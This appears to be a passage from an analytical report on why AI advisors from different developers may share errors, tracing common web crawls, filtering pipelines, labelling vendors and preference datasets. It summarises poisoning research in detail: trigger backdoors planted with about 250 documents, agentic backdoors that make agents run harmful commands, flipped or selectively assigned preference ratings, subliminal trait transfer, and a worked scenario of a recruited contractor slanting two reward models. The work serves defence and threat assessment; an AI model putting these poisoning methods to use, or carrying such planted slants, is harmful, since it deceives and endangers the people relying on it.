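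Faulty answer keys explain some of the most striking cases of models appearing to make the same mistake. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined 37 models on a test of more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all of them missed. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same option that the key marked wrong. In six of those seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. A reference answer is worth checking when strong models from every developer contradict it.

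But such cases are rare. Bradley found that every pair of models gave the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance, and that most of the answer keys were correct. Gorbett and colleagues' results also support this. The models' text answers had an error correlation of 0.28 on a curated set of simple statements with almost no labelling mistakes, and 0.24 on the dataset with the most such mistakes.

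That leaves habits and misconceptions that models from different developers share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the graduate-level science questions. The table covers the questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

| GPT-4.1 compared with | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
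| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The chance figures account for any tendency a model has to pick a particular letter, so that can't explain the matches. Ding asked every question many times, and on these errors both models usually gave the same wrong answer each time, so an official who asked again would usually have received it again. The samples are small, the result for Opus could be chance, and some of the answer keys may be wrong. On six of the 46 questions, all four models were wrong, and on one of those they all answered D where the listed answer is B.

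The nine models in Kohli's panel also shared a bias toward the label "contradiction". It made up about half of the wrong labels on the items that all nine missed, although it was the correct label for only a sixth of the test. If a government's AI advisors shared this bias and tended to read an ambiguous customs notice as contradicting an earlier one, consulting more of them would not correct the reading.

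The source of these habits is less certain. Developers train on much of the same web text, which would give their models the same misconceptions. Post-training may add to the effect. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models post-trained to follow instructions, and *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* attributes the similarity to training on preferences. A different internal design may not be enough to prevent it, judging by the few models that Goel and colleagues could check. All of this evidence comes from comparing finished models. To isolate the effect of common data, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on separate data and see whether they shared fewer mistakes.

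Models' errors overlap more as accuracy rises, partly because better models stop making easy mistakes, so their remaining errors are concentrated on hard questions and questions with faulty answer keys. But better models also make fewer errors, so fewer false claims can get past two advisors even when their errors overlap more. Suppose two advisors each accept 10% of false claims and their error correlation is 0.3. Then 3.7% of false claims get past both. If their successors each accept 5% with a correlation of 0.4, only 2.2% get past both. The ministry is better off, although the second advisor now catches 57% of the first one's errors instead of 63%.

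### Honest errors and deliberate ones

All these measurements concern unintentional mistakes. In the prediction-market experiment, the researchers did instruct some agents to bet against the truth, but that shows how a group copes with saboteurs, not whether one campaign could deceive models from several developers.

An error correlation of 0.26 or 0.39 measured on an exam can't be used to estimate the correlation under attack, which could be far lower if the adversary tampers with one developer's model, or far higher if false web pages reach every advisor. Using models from different developers may also matter more than the exam results suggest. Two models from one company differ in their ordinary errors almost as much as models from two companies do, but a single insider could tamper with both.

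In the Global Disinformation Index's test, which is closer to the ministry's problem, models from two developers repeated 70% and 71% of contested Kremlin-aligned claims. If both faced the same claims, they must have had at least 41% of them in common, because the two rates add up to 141%. The overlap would have been about 50% if the models had erred independently, and it could have been as high as 70%. Only a claim-by-claim comparison can show the actual overlap. To find out how much of it an attack causes, researchers would also need to ask the same models the same questions with the planted material removed.

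## Web training data that developers hold in common

Advisors A and B in the ministry's example come from different companies but learned from largely the same web text. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a small non-profit in California that has been copying web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), its archive holds more than 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month. Nearly half of a typical month's pages are in English. The archive leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media.

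*Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a Mozilla study of Common Crawl, reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023. At least 30 of them (64%) were trained on some version of Common Crawl's web archive. The true number may be higher, because some developers, including those of GPT-4 and Llama 2, disclosed nothing about their training data. Most developers used a version of the archive that someone else had filtered.

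Companies have since replaced most of those models, but many developers who publish their data still start from the same archive, Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues report that it supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind the open Olmo 3 models. It also supplies every document in FineWeb and DCLM, two open corpora that other developers reuse.

### From a web page to a training corpus

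Suppose the neighbour's intelligence service publishes a page claiming that its threats to close the border crossing are always a bluff. Before the page can influence a model, it has to get through crawling, text extraction, filtering, duplicate removal and mixing. Two developers may treat it differently at each step.

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies them. Common Crawl's crawler favours websites that many others link to, directly or through a chain of links, and takes more pages from the best-connected ones. If it copies a planted page, every developer who relies on Common Crawl's archive alone can receive that page. These developers will all miss any page the crawler skips, because no later filter can recover a page that nobody fetched, as Paris et al. (2026) point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*.

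Developers who use the same web archive can still have different training data if they collect it at different times. *Olmo 3* (2025) drew on 104 crawls, the last from late 2024. A page first published in 2025 cannot be in those crawls, but it may be in the training data of a competitor who started later.

Some companies also run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, and website owners can ask any crawler to stay away. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 10.6% of the million most-visited websites block GPTBot, 9.1% block ClaudeBot and 9.5% block Common Crawl. Several newspapers, including *The Times*, *Bild* and *Le Monde*, allow OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements and block others, which presumably gives OpenAI text that its competitors lack.

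Blocking crawlers does little to keep planted pages out of training data, because the owner of a propaganda site wants it to be crawled. Among news outlets that a media-rating service rated highly factual, 55% blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of outlets rated low. Developers are therefore more likely to have unreliable news sites in common than reliable ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that the share of FineWeb's text from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% in its 2020 release to 0.26% in 2025, although they did not establish that blocking caused the fall.

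After the crawl, software extracts the main text of each page and removes menus and other surrounding material. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran the same crawled pages through three common extraction programs and then applied identical filters. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one program, only 39% passed with more than one. DCLM, FineWeb and a third large corpus, Nemotron-CC, each use a different one of the three programs. The choice of extraction program, though unrelated to security, could therefore determine which developers receive the planted page.

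Filtering removes far more. Olmo 3's developers kept 15% of the 252.6 billion documents they began with. They dropped pages that had banned words in their addresses, were very short, very long or repetitive, or were not in English. These filters would remove a planted page in the neighbour's own language, though a developer building a multilingual model might keep it. The team took its lists of banned words from FineWeb and another open corpus, and its rules on length and repetition from DCLM. When developers borrow from one another like this, a page that passes one project's filters is more likely to pass another's.

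Many developers then score the remaining pages for quality, and their choices differ more at this step. *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a small open model, describes two popular scoring programs. The one behind FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, favours educational material, while DCLM's lets through more conversational writing. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) applied versions of both to one crawl from 2021 and listed the 1,000 websites that contributed most under each. Only 368 websites were on both lists. Some developers use neither program. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing both and then training a new one, which agreed better with the developers' own quality judgements.

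Quality filters of this kind do not check whether a page is true. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied a service, run by an opponent of AI, that feeds crawlers text and code containing deliberate errors. Two-thirds of the code samples inspected by hand were defective, yet 93.6% of the service's code passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of genuine code.

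Developers also delete near-identical copies of the same text, so a page that the neighbour's service posts a thousand times may appear only once in a corpus. The choice of which copy to keep can be arbitrary, so two developers may keep the same text from different addresses.

Finally, each developer decides how much of each source to use. SmolLM2's developers found that a mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM worked well. *Gaperon* (2025), a family of French and English models, also uses FineWeb-Edu, alongside the best-scoring pages of another web corpus. Combining open corpora this way removes some of the differences in training data that different filters create, because a page needs to pass only one filter to enter the mixture.

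Graf and colleagues estimated how much planted text would get through the pipeline used for Dolma 3. They inserted comments into copies of Common Crawl pages. Only 3.4% of the pages had a comment section. On those pages, 72% of the planted comments survived extraction, and 5.5% of these then got through the filters. Together, these rates mean that about 0.13% of crawled pages could carry planted comments into the corpus, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3.

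Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. A false statement about the border crossing could therefore survive in new words, which would make it harder to trace.

### How far open corpora overlap

Estimates of overlap depend heavily on how researchers measure it. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison of ten corpora, found that half of the unique documents in RedPajama also appeared in C4, an older corpus. But fewer than 1% of the documents in C4, RedPajama or a third web corpus, OSCAR, appeared word for word in all three. Exact matching misses pages that two projects formatted differently. Elazar and colleagues suspected this was why C4's documents made up only 0.04% of a corpus ten times its size that drew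 on a larger set of the same crawls.

Methods that allow for small differences find more overlap. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) searched seven Arabic corpora for near-duplicates and found that more than 40% of the text was duplicated between them. Removing the duplicates left 56% of the documents from FineWeb-2, a general web corpus, compared with 98.5% of those from a collection of PDF files.

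Corpora that use unusual sources overlap least with the rest. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a collection from German academic websites and reports that 88% of its documents matched nothing in three other German corpora. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) built *Common Corpus* from openly licensed and out-of-copyright material, including government records, old books and newspapers, and scientific papers. When they compared it with the 1,000 leading web domains in FineWeb, less than 2% of pages and 1% of domain names overlapped. Even where the two cover the same site, the content can differ. For example, Common Corpus often includes the full PDF of a scientific paper, while a web crawler usually collects only the page with the abstract.

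Low overlap between two corpora does not necessarily protect a ministry that consults models trained on them, because an adversary can get different pages into each. Suppose an adversary plants 10,000 pages, and two developers' filters each independently keep 4% of them. Each corpus then contains about 400 planted pages, but a page-by-page comparison would find only about 16 in both.

Training models on different types of sources offers better protection. An adversary who can publish web pages cannot add anything to nineteenth-century newspapers that a library has already scanned, and national corpora might offer a similar benefit. But old newspapers contain nothing about this year's border policy, so most developers who train on such collections will probably add recent web text. An adversary could then influence their models through the same web pages.

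### What outsiders know about the leading models

The leading commercial developers do not release their training corpora, so outsiders cannot make these comparisons for the models a ministry is most likely to consult. Some developers disclose the total size, which does not show which pages they used. Langlais and colleagues, for example, list DeepSeek v3, Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 among models trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The companies' own crawlers and licensing agreements show that they collect text beyond Common Crawl, but not how much of the final mixture it makes up.

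The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. A summary can show that two developers both used Common Crawl or licensed the same archive, but not whether both kept a particular page. It would not help an official find out how much planted text about one border crossing reached each model.

The open corpora are therefore the best available guide to the leading models' training data, but they could overstate or understate how much of it the models share. Private archives and secret filters would make the models' data less alike than the open corpora suggest. But a developer who needs 36 trillion tokens cannot be as selective as FineWeb-Edu, which kept 1.3 trillion, and may have to accept most of the usable web. Two such developers would have a great deal of text in common. Without better disclosure, a ministry should assume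 that manipulation through the open web could reach every model whose developer has not shown otherwise.

### How little planted text is enough

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that poisoning data on this scale was practical. Zhang and colleagues recount that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large image datasets for about $60. The datasets linked to images on other people's websites, and some of those domains had expired. Anyone who bought the domains could have changed what later users of the datasets downloaded, at any company.

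Zhang and colleagues searched text corpora for deliberately misleading or worthless material. They found 564 documents in Common Crawl from three web addresses running tools built to waste crawlers' time or corrupt training data. They also found one such page in FineWeb. These are minimum figures because the researchers could only trace addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's training data to make it produce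 gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the effect. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean data.

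This finding applies only partly to a ministry, because gibberish is easy to notice and the neighbour's service wants a fluent, plausible "no" instead. Further training on clean text also gradually weakened the backdoor in a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a planted behaviour would survive post-training. They trained models of three sizes on FineWeb with planted documents added, then gave them full, clean post-training to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a harmful command whenever a user's request contained an ordinary piece of text.

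The backdoor survived and became stronger as the models grew. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival and found the opposite. The table compares the two experiments after clean post-training. Planted text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data in both.

| Experiment | Measure | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues | Increase in how often the model prefers the planted company | 7.4 points (65 million parameters) | 2.6 points (1.3 billion) |
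| Hu and colleagues | Requests on which the agent gives the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts | 13% (600 million) | 93% (4 billion) |

Before post-training, Graf and colleagues' planted text had shifted preferences by about 19 points in both models, so post-training removed most of the effect in the larger one. Several differences could explain why the two experiments disagree. Ordinary post-training contains many examples of balanced answers, which may weaken a general preference, but it probably contains nothing that contradicts a rare link between a trigger and a command. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models retain such links better. Their measure also favours the attacker, since it counts an attack as successful if it works once in 32 attempts.

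The 93% result also took far more planted text than Souly and colleagues used. By Hu and colleagues' figures, 0.1% of their corpus is about 500,000 documents. They tried smaller amounts only with a different, less effective trigger. With that trigger, cutting the planted text to 2,500 documents lowered the success rate from 20% to 1.4%. That was a single training run, and another with 20 times as many planted documents had a success rate of only 0.8%, so these low rates are too noisy to compare. The number of documents an attacker needs evidently depends on the behaviour, so 250 should not be taken as a general threshold.

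A slanted view of the neighbour's intentions is more like the preference that Graf and colleagues planted than like a harmful command. This is mildly reassuring for the ministry, although the largest model in that study was tiny by current standards. If the slant appeared only when someone mentioned the crossing, it would be closer to the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted, and clean post-training might not remove it.

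None of these attacks requires the adversary to know which model will learn from the planted text. Hu and colleagues state that their attacker has no information about the model's design, the rest of its data or its later training. Souly and colleagues found that the same number of planted documents was enough at every model size they tested. An adversary can therefore publish the text once and let every developer's crawler collect it.

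Shared web data weakens the argument that an adversary would have to poison two separate training corpora to corrupt two AI advisors. If enough planted pages end up in both corpora, poisoning the second takes no extra work.

No one yet knows how often one campaign would succeed against several developers. Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues placed the planted documents directly in the training data, so their results do not account for documents lost during crawling and filtering. Graf and colleagues measured those losses, but only for one pipeline. Researchers could test the question directly by following the same planted pages through several developers' pipelines and then questioning the finished models. They would also have to assume that nobody tampers with post-training.

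### Treating repeated pages as good pages

Developers can wrongly treat agreement about web pages as confirmation, as officials do with agreement among advisors. Alrashed and Orabona propose using the overlap between corpora as a free quality filter. They reason that a page is probably worth keeping if several research groups with different filters all kept it, and they describe each group's pipeline as casting an independent "vote".

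An Arabic model trained only on documents that appeared in at least two corpora scored 4.5% higher than one trained on the best single corpus, and a Turkish model trained the same way scored 5.5% higher than one trained on FineWeb-2. The method makes sense for filtering out ordinary low-quality pages, since a page that passes one filter by accident is less likely to pass several.

A planted page can easily get into several corpora. Most of them draw on Common Crawl, so a single visit by its crawler can make the page available to all that do. The corpora's filters also share rules, and a well-written falsehood can satisfy all of them. Alrashed and Orabona call a text's appearance in several corpora a sufficient but not necessary sign of quality. That may be true of text that nobody is trying to manipulate, but an adversary can produce the same agreement between corpora by publishing pages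 that are easy to find and pleasant to read.

The method also discards documents that only one group collected. These include much of ArabicWeb24, the best single Arabic corpus in the comparison. If many developers adopted this method, they would drop the specialised material that now distinguishes their corpora and keep the pages that others already have, including any planted pages that had spread widely enough for more than one group to collect them.

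## Labelling vendors, preference datasets and training recipes that developers share

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining but has a more direct effect on a model's judgement. Web text can teach a model that the neighbour has often threatened to close the crossing, while post-training teaches it whether a good briefing takes such threats seriously. Leading developers buy post-training data from a few companies and can also use public collections or other developers' models. Tampering at one supplier could therefore influence several of the ministry's advisors.

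### What developers can share at each step

To turn a pretrained model into an assistant, a developer first trains it on demonstrations. The model then writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. The developer uses many such preference pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers as the raters would. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the assistant answers many more questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

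Reward models commonly learn scores that fit this formula:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If raters prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, the reward model learns to score A about 0.85 higher. It also scores answers that nobody rated, so a few raters' slant can spread to questions they never saw. Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs, which is called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

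| Step | What the developer needs | What several developers may share |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Questions with ideal answers | Vendors and their workers; answers written by another company's model |
| Preference pairs | Two answers and a verdict | Vendors; public datasets; a "judge" model that replaces human raters |
| Reward model | A model that scores answers | A published reward model; the preference pairs behind it |
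| Reinforcement learning | Tasks and a way to grade them | Practice tasks and grading criteria from vendors; published recipes |

In 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on data workers, a worker at the vendor Mercor describes making demonstrations. Several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask, then an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Nobody told her whose model she was training, and her managers referred only to "the client".

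Vendors matter most for questions that a computer cannot mark. A developer can check automatically whether a program runs, but not whether a financial analysis is good, so developers pay professionals to write grading criteria. A judgement about whether the neighbour is bluffing is also hard to mark automatically.

Public datasets are a second shared source, at least in research. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) and the later *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* used the same preference dataset, which Anthropic had released. For each pair of answers in the dataset, a single worker wrote the question and ranked the answers.

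A published training recipe affects how much tampering survives training, although the recipe itself cannot contain a planted claim. Developers who follow the same recipe are therefore likely to be vulnerable to the same attacks.

### Who supplies whom

Mercor's main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of general-purpose models. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) also names Meta as a customer. The table separates relationships companies have acknowledged from those based on press reports.

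| Vendor | Developers linked to it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | OpenAI | OpenAI reportedly said it was investigating whether a breach at Mercor had exposed its training data |
| Mercor | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta | Press reports |
| Scale AI | Meta | Meta's investment in 2025 |
| Scale AI | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | Press reports, which may describe past work |
| Surge AI | OpenAI | Press report that Surge's workers helped to train ChatGPT |
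| UniPat | Alibaba, Tencent | Unconfirmed reports of investment talks |
| US labelling firms | The six largest Chinese developers | Press reports |

Meta's investment valued Scale AI at more than $29 billion, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article on the data industry. The investment gave Meta a stake in a company that had long supplied its competitors, so those competitors had a reason to take sensitive work elsewhere. Mercor's revenue grew by 70% in the year to mid-2026, which is consistent with such a move but doesn't prove it. If Scale's clients moved to Mercor, they replaced one common supplier with another.

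Adding a Chinese model may not avoid these suppliers. The six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia and hopes to win Chinese developers as clients, according to two people cited in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. China has its own vendors, but competing developers may share those too. Alibaba and Tencent reportedly both discussed investing in UniPat, a data company less than a year old.

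A March 2026 breach at Mercor shows how far one attack on a supplier can reach. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes how attackers had put malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source library that Mercor used. Mercor confirmed the breach, and 虎嗅网 puts the leak at four terabytes. Two unnamed sources told WIRED that Meta had paused its work with Mercor (*Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach*, 2026), and the pause was still in force in July. According to Claw Times, OpenAI told WIRED that it was investigating how the breach might have exposed its training data.

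These reports describe data theft rather than tampering, but an intruder who can copy a vendor's files may also be able to change them. Leaked grading criteria would also show an adversary which answers developers reward.

虎嗅网 reports that some vendors also misled their clients by passing off computer-generated data as the work of experts. Developers that tested what they had bought found some of it so messy that they blacklisted the suppliers. Developers can therefore catch bad data when it makes a model measurably worse, but a slant on one country's politics would probably not lower any score they track.

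### How much tampered feedback is enough

Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest rater who wanted a model to obey harmful requests whenever a secret word appeared. They added the word to some questions in Anthropic's dataset and swapped the preference labels so that the harmful answer was marked as better. With 0.5% of the pairs (212) altered, the reward model's accuracy at telling safe answers from harmful ones fell from 75% to 44% when the word was present. Its accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall, even with 10% altered.

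Getting the behaviour into the finished assistant was much harder and required corrupting about 5% of the pairs. During reinforcement learning, the attacker no longer chooses the answers or the verdicts and has to rely on the corrupted reward model. A smaller share of pairs was enough when the attacker targeted a single topic or the developer trained for longer.

Later experiments found that the share depends on the recipe and on how many steps the attacker can reach. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* tested a similar backdoor on two recipes, one using DPO and the other using a reward model with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method.

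| Recipe | Tampered demonstrations | Tampered preference pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.5% | None | Attack fails |
| DPO | None | 2% | Works on every triggered request |
| DPO | 0.5% | 1% or less | Works on nearly every triggered request |
| PPO | 2% | None | Attack fails |
| PPO | None | 5% | Attack fails |
| PPO | 2% | 5% | Attack works |

The percentages for demonstrations refer only to the 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests, so 0.5% is about 22 examples. Preference training on untampered pairs suppressed a backdoor planted only in the demonstrations, but a small amount of tampering with the pairs brought it back. A developer who checks each dataset separately might conclude that neither is dangerous.

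The PPO rows give the ministry a reason to use advisors trained with different methods. If two developers bought the same tampered preference pairs, the backdoor might work in a model trained with DPO but fail in one trained with PPO, and the two advisors would then disagree. This argument is weaker if the same vendor also supplied the demonstrations.

*SAFER* (2025) cites work in which attackers manipulated models by reversing a smaller share of the verdicts, only 0.3%. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic attacker is a rater who can reverse verdicts but cannot write questions or answers. Its method converts an existing attack into one that produces the same reward model with fewer reversals.

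Some developers also train their models on votes from ordinary users, so people whom no vendor has hired can influence the training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user who got a model to produce false financial news some of the time and voted for it. The model chose the false option in 34% of multiple-choice tests before the attack, and in 73% after training on 100 such votes among 10,000 honest ones.

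But in open-ended answers, which are closer to a briefing, the false news did not appear at ordinary volumes of tampering. In a preliminary test in which half of 10,000 votes were malicious, 16% of open-ended answers contained the planted content. When an attacker could write training examples directly, 200 examples out of 2,000 were enough to make the model give the planted falsehood in 93% of open-ended answers. A contractor who writes answers is therefore a much greater threat to the ministry than a user who votes on them.

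### Slanting a model with honest ratings

A vendor can slant a model without falsifying any ratings. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, took real ratings of chatbot safety and changed only who rated which answer. They used each person's past ratings to predict which answers that person would find unsafe, then assigned people to answers they were likely to rate strictly. Each person's workload, the number of ratings per answer and the demographic mix of each answer's raters stayed the same.

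In one test, the share of new answers that the trained model flagged as unsafe rose from 16% to 72%. In three others it rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and chance could explain one of those increases. The largest increase came from only 312 ratings, so it may not carry over to a commercial dataset. But an auditor checking for dishonest ratings would have found none in any of the four tests.

Whoever chooses which pairs to keep has similar power. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) start with a public preference dataset and an instruction such as "respond in Spanish". For each pair, they measure how much the instruction raises a model's probability of writing the preferred answer, and subtract the same figure for the rejected answer. They then keep the pairs with the largest differences. Each pair is only faintly related to the instruction, but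 the effects of thousands of pairs add up. Models trained on the selected pairs replied in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish.

This works across model families, so one person could publish a "cleaned" version of a popular dataset and influence every developer who adopted it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applied the method to the public Tulu 2.5 dataset. Training on 25,000 pairs selected from 740,000 made models more likely to flatter users or show harmful intentions. Developers can test a suspect dataset with a tool built by the same researchers, which recovers a description of the hidden trait from the selected pairs.

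Such slants are harder to detect because honest raters also disagree with one another. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent raters from real data, and the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

### Traits that pass from one model to another

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that distillation can pass on traits that are not visible in the training text, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers often named the owl as its favourite animal.

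The effect seemed to require the teacher and student to start from the same base model. When Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by GPT-4o, the preference almost disappeared. This result supports using models from different developers, because it suggests that a hidden trait in one developer's model would not spread to a competitor's through such data.

Later work on number lists mostly supports this. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small students and compared them with controls whose teachers had no preference. They counted a student as affected if its preference for the animal was stronger than every control's.

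| Teacher and student | Students affected | Median rise in preference among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between families therefore exists but is weak. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found no cross-family transfer of a skill. Answers from a Qwen model trained to count letters raised another Qwen model's accuracy by as much as 32.5 points, to 59.8%, but left a Nemotron model's accuracy unchanged. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers the explanation that a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity, and that the numbers mainly carry the part of that direction specific to one model.

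The protection largely disappears when the teacher writes ordinary text. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a Gemma 3 model to favour a country, a religion or a politician while giving short answers to everyday requests. They deleted every answer that mentioned the target or that another model flagged as favourable to it. Student models from other developers still acquired the preference. When asked to name a favourite, Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan 96% of the time and a Llama model 74%, compared with 0% after identical training on neutral answers. Gemma 4, from the teacher's own developer, named him only 6% of the time, so sharing a developer with the teacher was a poor predictor of how far this trait spread.

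Draganov and colleagues tried 11 ways of cleaning the data, including having another model reword every answer, but none reliably stopped the transfer. Diluting the data did help, because the effect depended on the share of examples that were tainted, not their number. Most of the datasets were tainted throughout, so a developer who mixes answers from several sources would be safer.

Researchers disagree about what in the data transmits the preference. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) cites follow-up studies in which people and models could often identify the target by reading the filtered answers, which still contained subtle traces of it. This would explain why the two kinds of experiment differ, since a hint in the wording can influence any model that understands the language, while a pattern in random numbers has little effect on models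 other than the one that produced it.

The ministry's advisor C, trained on answers from A's model, could therefore have picked up a political slant despite its different base model. The risk also depends on how the developer trained C. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests with number lists, a student model named the teacher's favourite animal 3% of the time when training could adjust all its parameters. The figure was 87% with low-rank adaptation, a popular method that uses fewer computing resources and restricts how training can change the model.

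A model that replaces human raters can also pass on traits. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) told a judge model to love an animal, then had it choose between pairs of number lists written by a neutral model. Training the neutral model on these choices made it favour the animal. Both models were copies of Qwen 2.5, and nobody knows whether the effect occurs between models from different families.

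A shared judge model could spread ordinary mistakes too. Kim and colleagues also found that judge models are lenient towards errors they would make themselves, so developers who trained with the same judge would reward the same errors. This is one conceivable cause of unexplained similarities such as the one between Google's and Writer's models.

### Compared with poisoned web pages

Tampering with post-training requires better access than planting web pages, which anyone can publish. Mercor's workers sign contracts, undergo background checks and install monitoring software, and other workers review their work. The neighbour's service would have to recruit a worker, get one of its own people hired or break into the vendor's systems.

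In return, it would face far less competing data. A pretraining corpus contains trillions of tokens, while the experiments described here used between a few hundred and a few tens of thousands of examples. There are also few vendors, and a worker can slant a model without knowing which developer the project is for. Protecting post-training data would not make up for poisoned web text, since Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived clean post-training.

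### One contractor and two developers

In a hypothetical case, the companies behind advisors A and B each order 100,000 preference pairs from the same vendor. In each order, 400 pairs concern the neighbour's politics, and raters choose between an answer that treats a threat as a bluff and one that takes it seriously. Few of the vendor's workers know the language, so the same small team handles these pairs in both orders. The neighbour's intelligence service has recruited one member of the team, who rates 160 of the 400 pairs in each order.

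The evidence in these pairs is ambiguous, and honest raters split evenly, but the recruited contractor always prefers the "bluff" answer. Across the 400 pairs, that answer wins 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 100% = 70% of the time, so both reward models learn to score it about 0.85 higher.

Reinforcement learning can enlarge the slant. Developers usually subtract a penalty when the assistant drifts too far from its starting point, and the best balance between score and penalty satisfies

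final odds = starting odds × e^(score difference / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the assistant starts out undecided and β is 0.5, it ends up preferring the "bluff" answer 84% of the time. If the two advisors otherwise answer independently, the share of ambiguous questions on which both reassure the ministry rises from 25% to 71%.

The contractor supplied only 0.16% of each developer's ratings, less than the 0.5% that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model. But it supplied 40% of the ratings on this subject, and that share matters more to the attack than the overall one. Rando and Tramèr's attacker likewise supplied every pair that contained the secret word.

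The calculation assumes that the reward models learn the regional slant exactly and that training reaches the best balance. In practice, honest ratings about other countries' threats might weaken the effect. Either developer could also discover the slant by sending some of the 400 pairs to raters at another vendor. The ministry could not run that check, because it has no access to the pairs and probably doesn't know that A and B share a vendor.

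## Several advisors reading the same sources

A single planted web page can mislead several advisors within a day. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with its author in first place. The ranking was based on a championship that did not exist. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini chatbot, and the AI Overviews above Google's search results were repeating the ranking. Anthropic's Claude was not misled. OpenAI and Google had trained their models separately, but that gave no protection once both companies' products had found the same page.

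### From a question to an answer

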